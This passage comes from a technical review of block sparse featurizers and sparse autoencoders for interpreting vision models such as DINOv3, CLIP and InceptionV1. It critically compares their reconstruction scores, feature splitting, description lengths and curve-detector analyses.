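Suppose four features contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length. With equal weights, MFA reconstructs each at a quarter of its length, for an R² of 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44. Putting all the weight on one subspace gives a lower R² of 0.25, because it reconstructs one feature and misses the other three. This calculation leaves out much of the method, but MFA's overall reconstruction did level off near 0.47.

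Fel and colleagues repaired MFA by keeping its learned subspaces, choosing the k subspaces that best fit each activation, and fitting all their coefficients jointly. With optional fine-tuning, this raised the score to about 0.88. The learned subspaces were therefore mostly usable, and the averaging had caused much of the low score. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption that only one subspace is active.

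### Why a second test found lower scores

Jerpelea and Ananthram ran their own version of the test, also with 128 features in 128 dimensions and four per activation. They used 256 blocks of three atoms, with k = 4, and compared them with an SAE that had the same number of parameters and 12 active atoms. In a second dataset, they made some features tend to occur together. These are the mean R² scores:

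| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.77 comes from the scoring, because a single atom can account for at most half the variance of a circle, however well the SAE has learned it. The regrouped SAE is a fairer comparison. Against the better regrouping method, the BSF scored 0.12 higher on independent features and 0.18 higher on correlated ones. Correlation didn't change the SAE's own score, but it lowered the score after regrouping, which can merge features that merely co-occur.

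The BSF score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. A third run helps to explain the difference. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, rebuilt the dataset and trained the released code for all three designs, with four atoms per block. The Vanilla design averaged 0.968, Group Lasso 0.933 and Grassmannian 0.868. (The released Group Lasso code differs from the published description, because it leaves the codes of active blocks at full length instead of shrinking them.)

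Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian design, the weakest of the three here. A rough calculation shows why it performs poorly. It computes each block's code by projecting the whole activation onto that block's subspace, so the code also includes part of every other active feature. In 128 dimensions, a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average 3/128 of another feature's squared length. The three other active features therefore add an error of about 3 × 3/128 = 0.07, which limits R² to about 0.93 even if every block has the right subspace. The Vanilla design has a separate encoder that can learn to cancel some of this interference.

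The choice of design could account for roughly half the difference between 0.97 and 0.77. The rest may come from the smaller blocks, the training settings, or the missing multiplier γ. Jerpelea and Ananthram also used fixed settings for their main comparison, while Fel and colleagues reported the best result from a sweep.

### How features split between two blocks

Much of the lost accuracy in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test came from particular features. They trained ten BSFs on the same data with different seeds and counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Features almost always needed one or two blocks, and the rest did not reach 0.8 even with eight. One block nearly always recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori, but results for other shapes, such as circles and Swiss rolls, varied by seed.

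Every feature had a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so a block can learn each of these shapes. When Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the firing patterns of two runs, most blocks had one clear counterpart, and the exceptions were mainly blocks whose features tend to split. This suggests some stability across runs, but the comparison measures when blocks fire rather than whether they span the same subspace, and the data are synthetic.

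When a feature is split between two blocks, the blocks tend to cover nearly perpendicular directions, whereas in tiling they cover different stretches of the feature. Suppose one block covers a circle's horizontal axis and another covers its vertical axis. A point at 30 degrees is (0.87, 0.5), so the first block contributes (0.87, 0) and the second (0, 0.5). Both must be active to reconstruct the point. If four features are present and k = 4, activating both leaves only two blocks for the other three features. Activating only one leaves a squared error of 0.25 (the first) or 0.75 (the second) and loses the angle.

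Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Around the third pass over the data, both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature, and their subspaces became about twice as similar as those of random pairs. The two subspaces then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The proposed explanation is that each block learns only from the activations on which it fires, which reinforces its existing differences from its partner. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, removing either would raise the loss.

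Jerpelea and Ananthram acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Perpendicular blocks reconstruct a feature best when both are active, but the limit on active blocks discourages that. The pairs fired together more often than chance would predict, though still not very often. Removing either the auxiliary loss or the gradual change in k during training made no significant difference to splitting.

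Changing the size of the dictionary didn't help either. Features still split with 512, 256 and even 128 blocks, which is exactly one block per feature. Raising k made recovery worse, and with k = 8 every feature was spread over several blocks. This last result is the most worrying for real models, because if a patch contains fewer concepts than k, the spare active blocks still have to represent something, and dividing a concept among them is one way to lower the error.

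The opposite problem, one block holding several features, is harder to see in these scores. Suppose a block contains two segments at right angles. When one is present, the other is also present in only 3/127, or 2.4%, of activations. The block's contribution is correct in the rest, so the R² for each segment would still be about 0.98. A high recovery score therefore shows that one block can represent a feature, but not that the block is reserved for it. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that accounted for as many as three segments, which is why they tried, unsuccessfully, to mix block sizes.

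### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram did reduce splitting by changing how the BSF selects blocks. Tournament Top-K prevents two blocks with similar subspaces from being active together, so that one of them has to represent the shared feature alone. It works as follows:

1. For about the first 16 passes over the data, training uses ordinary top-k selection so that the blocks can begin to specialise.
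2. After that, for each activation, the method goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
3. It compares each block with those it has already accepted, using a measure of overlap, Ω, that counts only the directions the blocks actually use.
4. If Ω is above 0.1 for some accepted block, the method skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one. Otherwise it accepts the new block. It stops once it has k blocks.
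5. If Ω between two blocks rises above 0.5, the one with more wins becomes the permanent winner. The method then keeps that block whenever the two compete.

There are two thresholds because many pairs of blocks overlap early in training and later separate without help. A decision at 0.1 is right only about a third of the time, so it has to be reversible. If two blocks share a feature, they will be selected alternately, and each will have to reconstruct the whole feature alone. This makes their subspaces more alike and pushes Ω past 0.5. The early exclusions should have little effect on blocks with different features, which separate as usual.

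On the correlated dataset, the share of manifolds that the BSF recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (The starting figure matches the earlier mean R² by coincidence.)

The method might work less well on a real vision model. In the synthetic data the subspaces are random, so a large overlap is good evidence that two blocks share a feature. But a real model might represent cats and dogs in similar subspaces because the animals look alike. Tournament Top-K could then stop the two blocks from being active at the same time on a patch that contains information about both animals.

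### Blocks across CLIP and DINO

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, with three atoms per block and k = 64. They rendered images in which colour, position, orientation, frequency or shape varied, and found blocks dedicated to each property. However, when they removed or inserted blocks on ImageNet images, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. They give no figures, but we would expect this from the synthetic tests if k is larger than the number of concepts in a patch.

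They then tried to learn one set of blocks for two models. A crosscoder encodes the activations of models A and B into a single code and decodes that code with a separate dictionary for each model:

z = Π_k(x_A E_A + x_B E_B)

x̂_A = zD_A and x̂_B = zD_B

A block that is active for both models can contain two unrelated features, one from each model, instead of the shared feature it is meant to represent. For example, if a block has the coefficients (3, 4), the dictionary for A could use only the 3 and the dictionary for B only the 4. An ordinary crosscoder largely avoids this because each atom has only one coefficient, which scales the contributions to both models equally.

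On synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each of two models, A and B, the block crosscoder often merged exclusive features. Jerpelea and Ananthram made this much rarer by dividing the blocks in advance into three pools, one shared and one for each model. Blocks reserved for A have no atoms in B's dictionary, and blocks reserved for B have none in A's.

They trained this version on layer 10 of DINO and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model. It explained 71% of the variance for DINO and 66% for CLIP. They then matched its blocks to those of a BSF trained on each model alone, according to when the blocks fired:

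| | DINO BSF | CLIP BSF |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Of the matches, in the shared pool | 26% | 62% |
| In the DINO-only pool | 73% | 5% |
| In the CLIP-only pool | 1% | 33% |

Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are mostly a subset of DINO's, because the crosscoder may have recovered CLIP's features less well. The pool sizes could also affect the result, since training can use a DINO-only pool whether or not the features in it are exclusive to DINO. When they matched separately trained BSFs between the two models, they found few blocks that were truly private to one model, which is hard to reconcile with 73% of DINO's matches being in the DINO-only pool.

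### Training blocks with object masks

Tournament Top-K reduces splitting without labels, whereas Chang and Krutsylo use labels to specify during training which information belongs together. Their Guided Group Featurizers (GGF) are Vanilla BSFs trained with object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object in a photograph. After training, the BSF doesn't need masks to encode images.

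Chang and Krutsylo train on DINOv3 patch tokens from 2,000 COCO images covering 75 object categories. They initialize one block per category with the directions that account for most of the squared length of the patch tokens on that category's objects. They train for 7,640 steps on reconstruction alone, choose a block for each category based on the blocks' performance so far, and then train for another 3,000 steps with two added losses.

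The contrast loss asks whether the chosen block can reconstruct what distinguishes an object from its surroundings. For each object, they subtract the average patch token outside the category from the average on the object, which gives a difference δx. They compute the same difference, δr, from the block's contributions alone:

contrast loss = ‖δx − δr‖² / ‖δx‖²

If patches on a dog average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), then the difference is δx = (2, 0). A block that contributes half of this difference has δr = (1, 0) and a loss of 0.25. The surroundings may contain other objects, and attention spreads context between patches, so δx isn't a pure "dog" vector.

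The detection loss trains a simple classifier to predict from the block's norm whether a patch shows the category. It gives equal total weight to patches with and without the object, so that the background doesn't dominate. The full loss is

reconstruction + λ_C × contrast + λ_D × detection

and a controller adjusts the two weights during training.

The two main controls are an ordinary Vanilla BSF and supervised Vanilla, which has the same object losses but starts from random directions and keeps the weights fixed. Chang and Krutsylo also compare GGF with SLiCS, a method published by Zhi Li and colleagues in 2025 that gives each labelled concept its own set of atoms, with non-negative coefficients.

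### Coherence with 75 blocks

For their main comparison, Chang and Krutsylo gave every method 75 blocks of 12 atoms, since SLiCS needs one set per category and a small number makes it practical to review every block. They took six images that strongly activate each block, marked the relevant patches, and arranged the images in three fixed pairs. Three separate runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, without knowing the method, judged whether each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object type, part or material. They also judged whether one theme fitted at least five of the six images. The majority decided each case:

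| Categories with labels | Method | Pairs with a specific meaning | Blocks with one theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | GGF | 93.4% | 99.4% |
| All 75 | SLiCS | 83.4% | 97.1% |
| All 75 | Supervised Vanilla | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| All 75 | Vanilla BSF | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Half | GGF | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Half | Supervised Vanilla | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Half | Vanilla BSF | 60.4% | 64.4% |

Three runs of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave lower scores but also ranked GGF first. With all the labels, it scored GGF 9.5 points above SLiCS on specific pairs. The ranking is therefore more believable than the percentages. A study with human reviewers would still be useful, particularly because a vision-language model may recognise common objects more readily than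 textures or lighting.

The number of blocks also affects the comparison. With only 75, an unlabelled BSF has far fewer blocks than there are concepts in the photographs, so it can hardly avoid mixing concepts, while GGF can use its blocks for the categories under study. The gap between the two methods might be smaller with thousands of blocks.

These models aren't very sparse either. Each patch activates 32 of the 75 blocks, so up to 384 coefficients are used to represent an activation of 768 numbers. Even if the patches that activate a block most strongly share a meaning, the block may also be active on many patches that lack it.

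### How much one block detects and reconstructs

The coherence test uses only the strongest responses, so Chang and Krutsylo also measured how well one block detects a category across many images. They used 400 images to choose the best block for each category and to set a threshold that the block's response would exceed on about 5% of images without that category. On 1,500 other images, one GGF block detected its category in 90.6% of the images that contained it, compared with 79.6% for SLiCS. SLiCS had a slightly lower false positive rate, 4.7% compared with 5.1%.

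In a further test, half the categories had no labels during training. With GGF, one block detected 66.1% of the images for these unlabelled categories, compared with 59.2% with supervised Vanilla and 57.2% with an ordinary Vanilla BSF, all with about 5% false positives. This is better evidence than the coherence scores for the half-labelled models, which also include the blocks for labelled categories. But objects from the unlabelled categories could still appear in the training images, and their labels were still needed to choose the detecting blocks.

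Detecting an object doesn't require a block to contain all the information about it. Capture, which is 1 minus the total contrast error divided by the total squared length of the differences, tests this more directly. Chang and Krutsylo measured it on VOC2012, a smaller dataset with 19 usable categories, using 1,024 blocks and adding blocks one at a time:

| Method | Capture, one block | Four blocks | All blocks |
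|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 19.6% | 38.7% | 79.8% |
| Supervised Vanilla | 44.1% | 49.5% | 79.6% |
| GGF | 45.8% | 52.8% | 79.8% |

The object losses more than double what one block captures, but over 40% of the information that the dictionary reconstructs is still outside that block. Some of this may not belong to the object. For example, the difference between a boat and its surroundings includes the difference between boats and water, which other blocks could reasonably represent.

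Removing a block's contribution gives similar results. Chang and Krutsylo trained a linear classifier on the original VOC2012 activations, then subtracted the contribution of the block chosen for each category. The classifier's average precision for that category fell by 82 points for GGF, 62 for supervised Vanilla and 5 for Vanilla, while removing similar random blocks had almost no effect. But removing a GGF block also changed the scores for other categories almost twice as much as removing a supervised Vanilla block did, so the larger drop doesn't show that GGF's blocks are more specific to their categories.

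### What guidance adds and costs

A comparison on COCO with 4,096 blocks separates the parts of the method. Patch precision measures how well a block's norm ranks patches that show the object above those that don't:

| Training | Capture | Patch precision | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| With starting directions from masks | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
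| With object losses at fixed weights too | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Full GGF | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly help a block respond in the right place, while the object losses put more of the information in one block. The controller adds very little. Guidance lowers explained variance by about 3.4 percentage points, and both versions with object losses exceeded the limit on reconstruction error that Chang and Krutsylo set based on the unguided BSF. The extra computation is modest, with GGF taking 3.4% longer to train than supervised Vanilla on VOC2012.

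GGF's advantage over SLiCS is less clear than it appears from the final scores. In the COCO comparison with 75 blocks, GGF captured 40.9% and the trained SLiCS captured 25.4%, a gap of 15.5 points. Before training, when its atoms were still the starting directions from the masks, SLiCS captured 37.2%, which would reduce GGF's lead to 3.8 points. Training improved SLiCS's reconstruction but made it worse at representing objects with single blocks. Chang and Krutsylo also had to adapt SLiCS from whole images to patches, so the result may not apply to its original use.

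A version of GGF scored 0.982 on the synthetic manifolds, with every feature above 0.90. The Vanilla BSF scored 0.968. However, GGF's training loss here used the true contribution of each feature, which is much more information than an object mask provides. The result shows that a BSF can give each known feature its own block when training specifies the target, but it doesn't show that masks are enough to achieve this.

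GGF needs masks, which limits its use because nobody can draw masks for concepts that haven't been discovered yet. It improved results on withheld categories, which suggests that guidance may help beyond the labels, but those categories were also everyday objects. It is unclear whether object masks would help a BSF keep a shadow, a texture or the orientation of a curve in one block.

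## Blocks against single directions on DINOv3 activations

In synthetic data whose features have several dimensions, blocks recover the features better than single atoms do. Nobody knows the true features of DINOv3, so a comparison on its activations needs other measures. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues mainly compare how many bits each method needs to describe an activation, how well one unit (a block of a BSF or an atom of an SAE) detects an ImageNet class, and how smoothly a unit's activity varies across an image.

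### Why R² can't decide

Fel and colleagues trained the three BSF designs on patch tokens from the final layer of DINOv3's Base size, where each token has 768 numbers. They varied the block size b from 1 to 32, the number of blocks G from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks k from 8 to 64. They excluded combinations with more than 160,000 atoms or more than 400 active coefficients, which left 96 configurations per design and 288 in total.

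R² on new activations rose with G, k and b for all three designs. We would expect this whatever DINOv3's features look like, because each increase gives the model more freedom to fit the activations. Ranking the models by R² would therefore select the largest one.

When both models have the same number of atoms and active coefficients, the advantage switches to the SAE, which can combine any 48 atoms instead of having to choose them in 16 blocks of three.

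Larger blocks raised R² most in narrow dictionaries, and the gain shrank as the number of blocks, G, grew. Fel and colleagues explain that a wide dictionary can already cover a concept with several small blocks. With 4,096 blocks, raising the block size b from 1 to 4 also raises the number of atoms from 4,096 to 16,384, so some of the gain in narrow dictionaries may come from having more atoms.

### How accurate a reconstruction needs to be

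Describing an activation exactly would take an unlimited number of bits, so a comparison in bits needs a target accuracy. To choose one, Fel and colleagues tested how much error they could add to DINOv3's activations before the activations became less useful. They trained linear probes on the original activations to classify ImageNet images, label scene regions in the ADE20K dataset, and estimate depth in the NYUv2 dataset. They then froze the probes and ran them on activations with each value rounded to a multiple of a step size, using 13 step sizes from 0 to 7.

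Classification and segmentation performance barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. An R² of 0.8 allows very coarse rounding. For numbers from a standard normal distribution, rounding to the nearest multiple of about 1.5 gives this R² and turns almost every number into −1.5, 0 or 1.5.

Rounding adds small errors to every number, mostly unrelated to the image, and a probe that adds up 768 numbers averages much of this out. A featurizer with few active units may instead leave out an entire feature, such as the change in texture that indicates depth. An R² of 0.8 is therefore a reasonable minimum for a featurizer, but reaching it doesn't guarantee that the probes will still work. Running the frozen probes on the featurizer's reconstructions would test this directly.

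### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed comparing SAEs by description length, the number of bits it takes to send someone the activations by means of the SAE's codes. If k of m atoms are active and each coefficient takes B bits, the cost is at most about

k(B + log₂ m)

A public SAE for GPT-2 has 65 active atoms out of 25,000. With 7 bits per coefficient, its codes take about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 original numbers at 7 bits each. However, the SAE's reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

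Ayonrinde and colleagues found some connection between short descriptions and interpretability on MNIST, though a short description isn't necessarily interpretable. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had atoms resembling pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had atoms resembling whole digits, while denser ones had atoms for tiny fragments. Choosing the sparsest SAE would have favoured whole digits, which are less reusable than strokes.

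Fel and colleagues extend the measure to blocks and also charge for whatever the code misses:

description length = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks. C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the G blocks.

L(z) is the number of bits needed to encode the coefficients. A coefficient with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the squared error allowed per coordinate at the target accuracy. If σ² is 15 times δ, the coefficient takes 2 bits.

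L(r) applies the same formula to the residual, r = x − zD, along each of its 768 principal directions. A featurizer that reconstructs poorly therefore has a higher L(r).

The last term is the number of bits needed to encode the dictionary, divided by N, the number of activations it is used to represent. If N includes every patch of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a dictionary of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks adds only about half a bit per patch.

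Blocks can save many bits on the index. Identifying 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits. If each block has three atoms, an SAE with the same dictionary size and number of coefficients needs about 449 bits to identify 48 of 12,288 atoms. Fel and colleagues consider the index the most important term, both because of its size and because it distinguishes block codes from ordinary sparse codes.

### What the published curves compare

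However, their published curves don't compare those two codes. Each curve keeps G and k fixed while b grows, so the index cost is the same all along it. (If G counted atoms instead of blocks, the limits on size would leave 116 configurations per design, not 96.) For blocks of four, these are the two SAEs we could use as a baseline:

| Code | Atoms | Active coefficients | Index cost |
|---|---|---|---|
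| 16 of 4,096 blocks, b = 4 | 16,384 | 64 | 148 bits |
| SAE on the same curve | 4,096 | 16 | 148 bits |
| SAE with equal atoms and coefficients | 16,384 | 64 | 600 bits |

Any saving along a curve must therefore come from outside the index, mainly from the residual. Larger blocks explain more of the activation, which up to a point saves more bits than the extra coefficients use.

For the Grassmannian design, the description was shortest with a block size b between 2 and 4, and the best b fell as the dictionary widened. Fel and colleagues report that blocks beat single directions (b = 1) at every width and k. For the Vanilla design, the best b was between 1 and 3. The Group Lasso design tolerated the largest blocks but left more unexplained. Because the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value of b.

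Comparing blocks with SAEs at equal k is fairer than it sounds, because the bit count includes the blocks' extra coefficients. If blocks win at every width and k in the sweep, they also win at the SAE's best width and k in the sweep. But the SAEs in the sweep have at most 64 active coefficients, while the BSFs have up to 384. Adding one more atom to a code that uses 64 of 32,768 takes about 9 bits for the index, plus the bits for the coefficient. If that reduces the bits needed for the residual by more than it adds, an SAE with more than 64 active coefficients would do better than any SAE in the sweep.

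The b = 1 version of the Grassmannian design is also an unusual SAE, because its encoder must be the transpose of its dictionary. The b = 1 version of the Vanilla design is closer to an ordinary TopK SAE, and the case for blocks is weaker in that design. Fel and colleagues say that Vanilla blocks also need fewer bits than single directions, but this can't be true at every setting if the best block size is sometimes 1.

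The formula may put large Vanilla blocks at a disadvantage, though. The squared entries of a block's atoms add up to at most 1, so four equally long atoms can each have a length of at most ½. To make the same contribution to the reconstruction, their coefficients must be at least twice as large as those of unit-length atoms. This adds about one bit per coefficient because the formula ignores the atoms' lengths, or about 64 bits in total with 16 active blocks of four.

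The choice of formula also affects how much a smaller residual lowers the bit count. The standard formula assigns no bits to variance below δ, but Fel and colleagues used a smooth version that always assigns some, because it made the best block size more stable. If the residual has variance δ in all 768 directions, the standard formula gives 0 bits and the smooth one gives 384. Under the smooth version, larger blocks keep lowering the bit count by improving the reconstruction beyond the target accuracy.

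The last row of the table is the better baseline for testing whether grouping itself helps. The sweep contains 14 such pairs for each design, including the one in the table, but Fel and colleagues plot them in separate panels and don't compare them. Blocks would probably need fewer bits in total. In the table, their index takes 452 fewer bits than the SAE's. If δ is 20% of the average variance per coordinate and the BSF reaches an R² of 0.8, its whole residual takes at most 384 bits. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the SAE would then need more bits than the BSF unless its coefficients took fewer bits.

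But such an advantage would depend partly on how the formula counts the bits for the index, since it treats every set of 64 atoms as equally likely. If an SAE always uses the same four atoms together for one concept, a code that takes this into account could identify all four with almost as few bits as one block. Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar point about hierarchies, where a narrow feature needs bits only when its broader parent is active.

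The sweep is therefore evidence that a few extra coordinates per active unit are often worth adding on DINOv3, but it is weaker evidence that DINOv3's own features come in blocks.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may not use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how many it uses with the stable rank, which is roughly the total variance of the block's codes divided by the variance along their strongest direction. The stable rank ranges from 1, when the codes lie along a single line, to b, when they vary equally in all b directions.

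The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues infer that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

This figure depends heavily on the measure. Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, gives more weight to weak directions. With b = 16, the effective rank of Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks was about 60% to 66% of the block size, or roughly 10 dimensions. (For the Group Lasso it was about 17%, or fewer than 3, which fits its tendency to shrink codes.)

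Both figures can be right. For example, if one direction has a third of the variance and 15 others share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. Many blocks may therefore have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail could be part of the concept, or noise and leakage from other features.

Both measures also describe blocks, which may not match concepts. If a concept is spread over several blocks, as Jerpelea and Ananthram found for most features on DINOv3 and CLIP, it could have more dimensions than any one of those blocks. A block that merges two one-dimensional features could have a stable rank of 2 without containing a two-dimensional concept.

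Fel and colleagues find the low number unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. This explanation is speculative, since rank measures how many dimensions the codes span. For a circle or a helix, that is larger than the number of independent ways the feature can vary.

The average stable rank may also differ between models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports an average of about 5.3 for 16-dimensional blocks in MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. A useful control would be to train BSFs on random vectors with the same covariance as DINOv3's activations. If the resulting blocks also had a stable rank near 3, that value would be weak evidence about concepts.

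### Detecting a class with one unit

Description length doesn't measure whether people can interpret a block. As a partial test of this, Fel and colleagues looked for the single unit that best detects each ImageNet class. An SAE atom's score for an image is its largest signed coefficient on any of the 196 patches. For a block, they use logistic regression on the class labels to fit a direction inside its subspace, then take the largest value along that direction. In both cases they choose the threshold that gives the highest F₁.

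Blocks had a higher F₁ than the SAE at every k, and the gap widened as b grew. Fel and colleagues see this as a sign that blocks carry finer, more class-selective concepts. But fitting a direction gives blocks an advantage over SAE atoms, which have only one coefficient each. It also means that a block could score well for a class without being selective for it. For example, if a block fires on all dogs and represents differences between breeds inside its subspace, one fitted direction could detect beagles and another could detect poodles.

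The models also differ in size. With 32,768 units and b = 4, the BSF has 131,072 atoms and the SAE has 32,768. At k = 64, the BSF has 256 active coefficients and the SAE has 64.

The baseline SAE may be weaker at this test than the SAEs most people use. Its codes are signed, so one atom can represent different things with its positive and negative values. This might also be why DB-KSVD's atoms were worse than a TopK SAE's at identifying classes on DINOv2. Fel and colleagues also used one learning-rate schedule for the whole sweep and didn't tune the SAE separately.

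A fairer test would let a classifier combine b atoms of a larger SAE, or score each block by its norm alone. The published result still shows that a small subspace often contains much of the information that identifies a class, but not that a block detects a class better than an equally flexible group of atoms.

### Smoother maps

Objects, surfaces and shadows usually cover neighbouring patches, so a unit that represents one of them should have a fairly smooth activity map. For each image, Fel and colleagues took the eight units with the most energy and mapped each one on a 14-by-14 grid, using the norm of a block's code or the absolute value of an atom's coefficient. They scaled each map to length 1 and summed the absolute differences between neighbouring patches to get the total variation. Summing the squared differences instead gives a similar measure, the Dirichlet energy.

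Blocks had smoother maps than single directions at every k. At k = 64, the maps were about five times smoother with b = 4 than with b = 1.

Part of this follows from using the norm of a block's code as its map. Suppose a curve passes through three neighbouring patches, and a block represents its orientation with the codes (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The norm is 1 on all three patches, so the block's map is constant. An SAE with the same two directions has one map that falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0 and another that rises from 0 to 0.71 to 1.

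This helps anyone reading the maps, because the block shows the curve as one object. It is less convincing evidence that blocks find better concepts, because combining unrelated atoms might also smooth their maps. Researchers could check this by grouping an SAE's atoms at random. A unit that responds equally to every patch would get a perfect score whatever it represented.

### Probing the whole code

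Fel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the whole code for the three tasks from the rounding test. These probes did better than probes trained on the original activations on classification, and almost as well on segmentation and depth. Scores rose with k on all three tasks.

The encoder computes the codes from the activations, so the classification result isn't evidence that the codes contain new information. For this task, the researchers summarised each image by the largest absolute value of each coefficient over all patches. This gave the probe thousands of inputs instead of 768, and taking the maximum is a nonlinear step that may help by itself. The segmentation and depth results suggest that the codes keep most of the useful information without making it much easier to read. Fel and colleagues do not claim that blocks beat the SAE on these probes, so the results mostly support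 using sparse codes in general.

### Equal numbers of coefficients

The robot study better shows how the two methods compare with the same number of active coefficients. It compares 21 active blocks of three with 63 active atoms, from dictionaries with about the same total number of atoms, trained on the same data. Removing one block changed the robot's predicted movement more than removing one atom. The best single block also predicted variables such as the gripper's state better than the best single atom, particularly in the middle and later layers.

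Even here, comparing individual units favours blocks, because removing a block removes three coefficients and a linear probe can combine all three to predict a variable. When the researchers searched for small sets of units that would redirect the robot to another object, the results were mixed. For edits to image tokens, they needed about 20 blocks or 36 atoms, but the blocks contained about 61 coordinates, so the edit was not smaller. In new test conditions, the blocks reproduced 85% of the effect of replacing the original activations, and the atoms reproduced 97%. For edits to the word that names the object, the blocks reproduced 84% and the atoms 82%, with about two blocks needed compared with three or four atoms.

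The robot study concludes that BSFs are "not uniformly superior" to SAEs. It studied a different kind of model, so its results don't show how a matched comparison on DINOv3 would turn out. Having fewer units to inspect could still be useful, but only if a person can understand a three-dimensional block about as easily as a single atom, which none of these comparisons measures.

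## Curves, lighting and steering with blocks

Individual cases show more directly than averages whether a person can understand a block. Fel and colleagues present three in *Structuring Sparsity*: the orientation of curves in InceptionV1, lighting in DINOv3, and control over the images that SDXL generates. The curves are the best test because other researchers had already studied them with neurons and SAEs.

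### Ten neurons and the gaps between them

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. They drew artificial curves, varied the orientation and radius, and recorded how the neurons responded. Each neuron's response falls off roughly as a Gaussian on either side of its preferred orientation, and the neuron barely fires at about 45 degrees from it. Colour and brightness make little difference to the response.

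The ten bumps are spread around the whole circle, with two large gaps and some smaller ones between them. Other neurons in the layer respond to curves at two quite different orientations, and these "double curve" neurons help fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on this layer and four earlier ones. The SAE for 3b had an L1 penalty and eight times as many atoms as inputs. Some atoms matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. One double-curve neuron, 3b:359, split mainly into three atoms, one for each of its two orientations and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with larger L1 penalties. The maximum activation of the third atom fell, while the maximum activations of the other two rose. Shrinkage alone would have lowered all three, so the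 result supports Gorton's suspicion.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic evaluation. The SAE for 3b also covered only the layer's branch with 5-by-5 filters. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches together, even the features most concentrated in that branch had about a fifth of their positive weight outside it. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so leaving out the other branches matters less for them than for the rest of the layer.

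### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, and found one block that is active for curves at every orientation. They plot it beside neurons and SAE atoms that each cover a narrow range. (They label the atoms as TopK and credit Gorton, whose SAEs used an L1 penalty, so it is unclear which SAE the atoms come from.)

To see how the block represents orientation, they recorded its contribution m(θ) as a curve turned through 360 degrees in 1,800 steps. The contribution ends where it began, so it traces a closed loop, and Fourier analysis can write it as a sum of waves:

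m(θ) = average + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Here a_ω and b_ω are vectors in the block's subspace, and ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first mode takes each value once per full turn of the curve. The second repeats every 180 degrees and the third every 120. The share of variance in mode ω is ‖a_ω‖² + ‖b_ω‖² divided by the same sum over all modes:

| Response | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
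| Network, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Null test, first mode only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null test, first mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The null tests check whether the higher modes could be an artefact. Fourier analysis can express any loop, even a noisy one, so some power in the higher modes proves little. Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The noise spread over hundreds of modes and left almost nothing in the second and third. An input with only the first mode produced only the first mode, as expected, because a block that is always active computes a linear function of its input and can't create new modes. The higher modes therefore come from InceptionV1.

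This rules out noise, but it is a weak test because almost any smooth loop other than a perfect circle would have much more power in its low modes than the noise does. Independent noise at 1,800 angles jumps from each angle to the next, whereas the network's response changes gradually.

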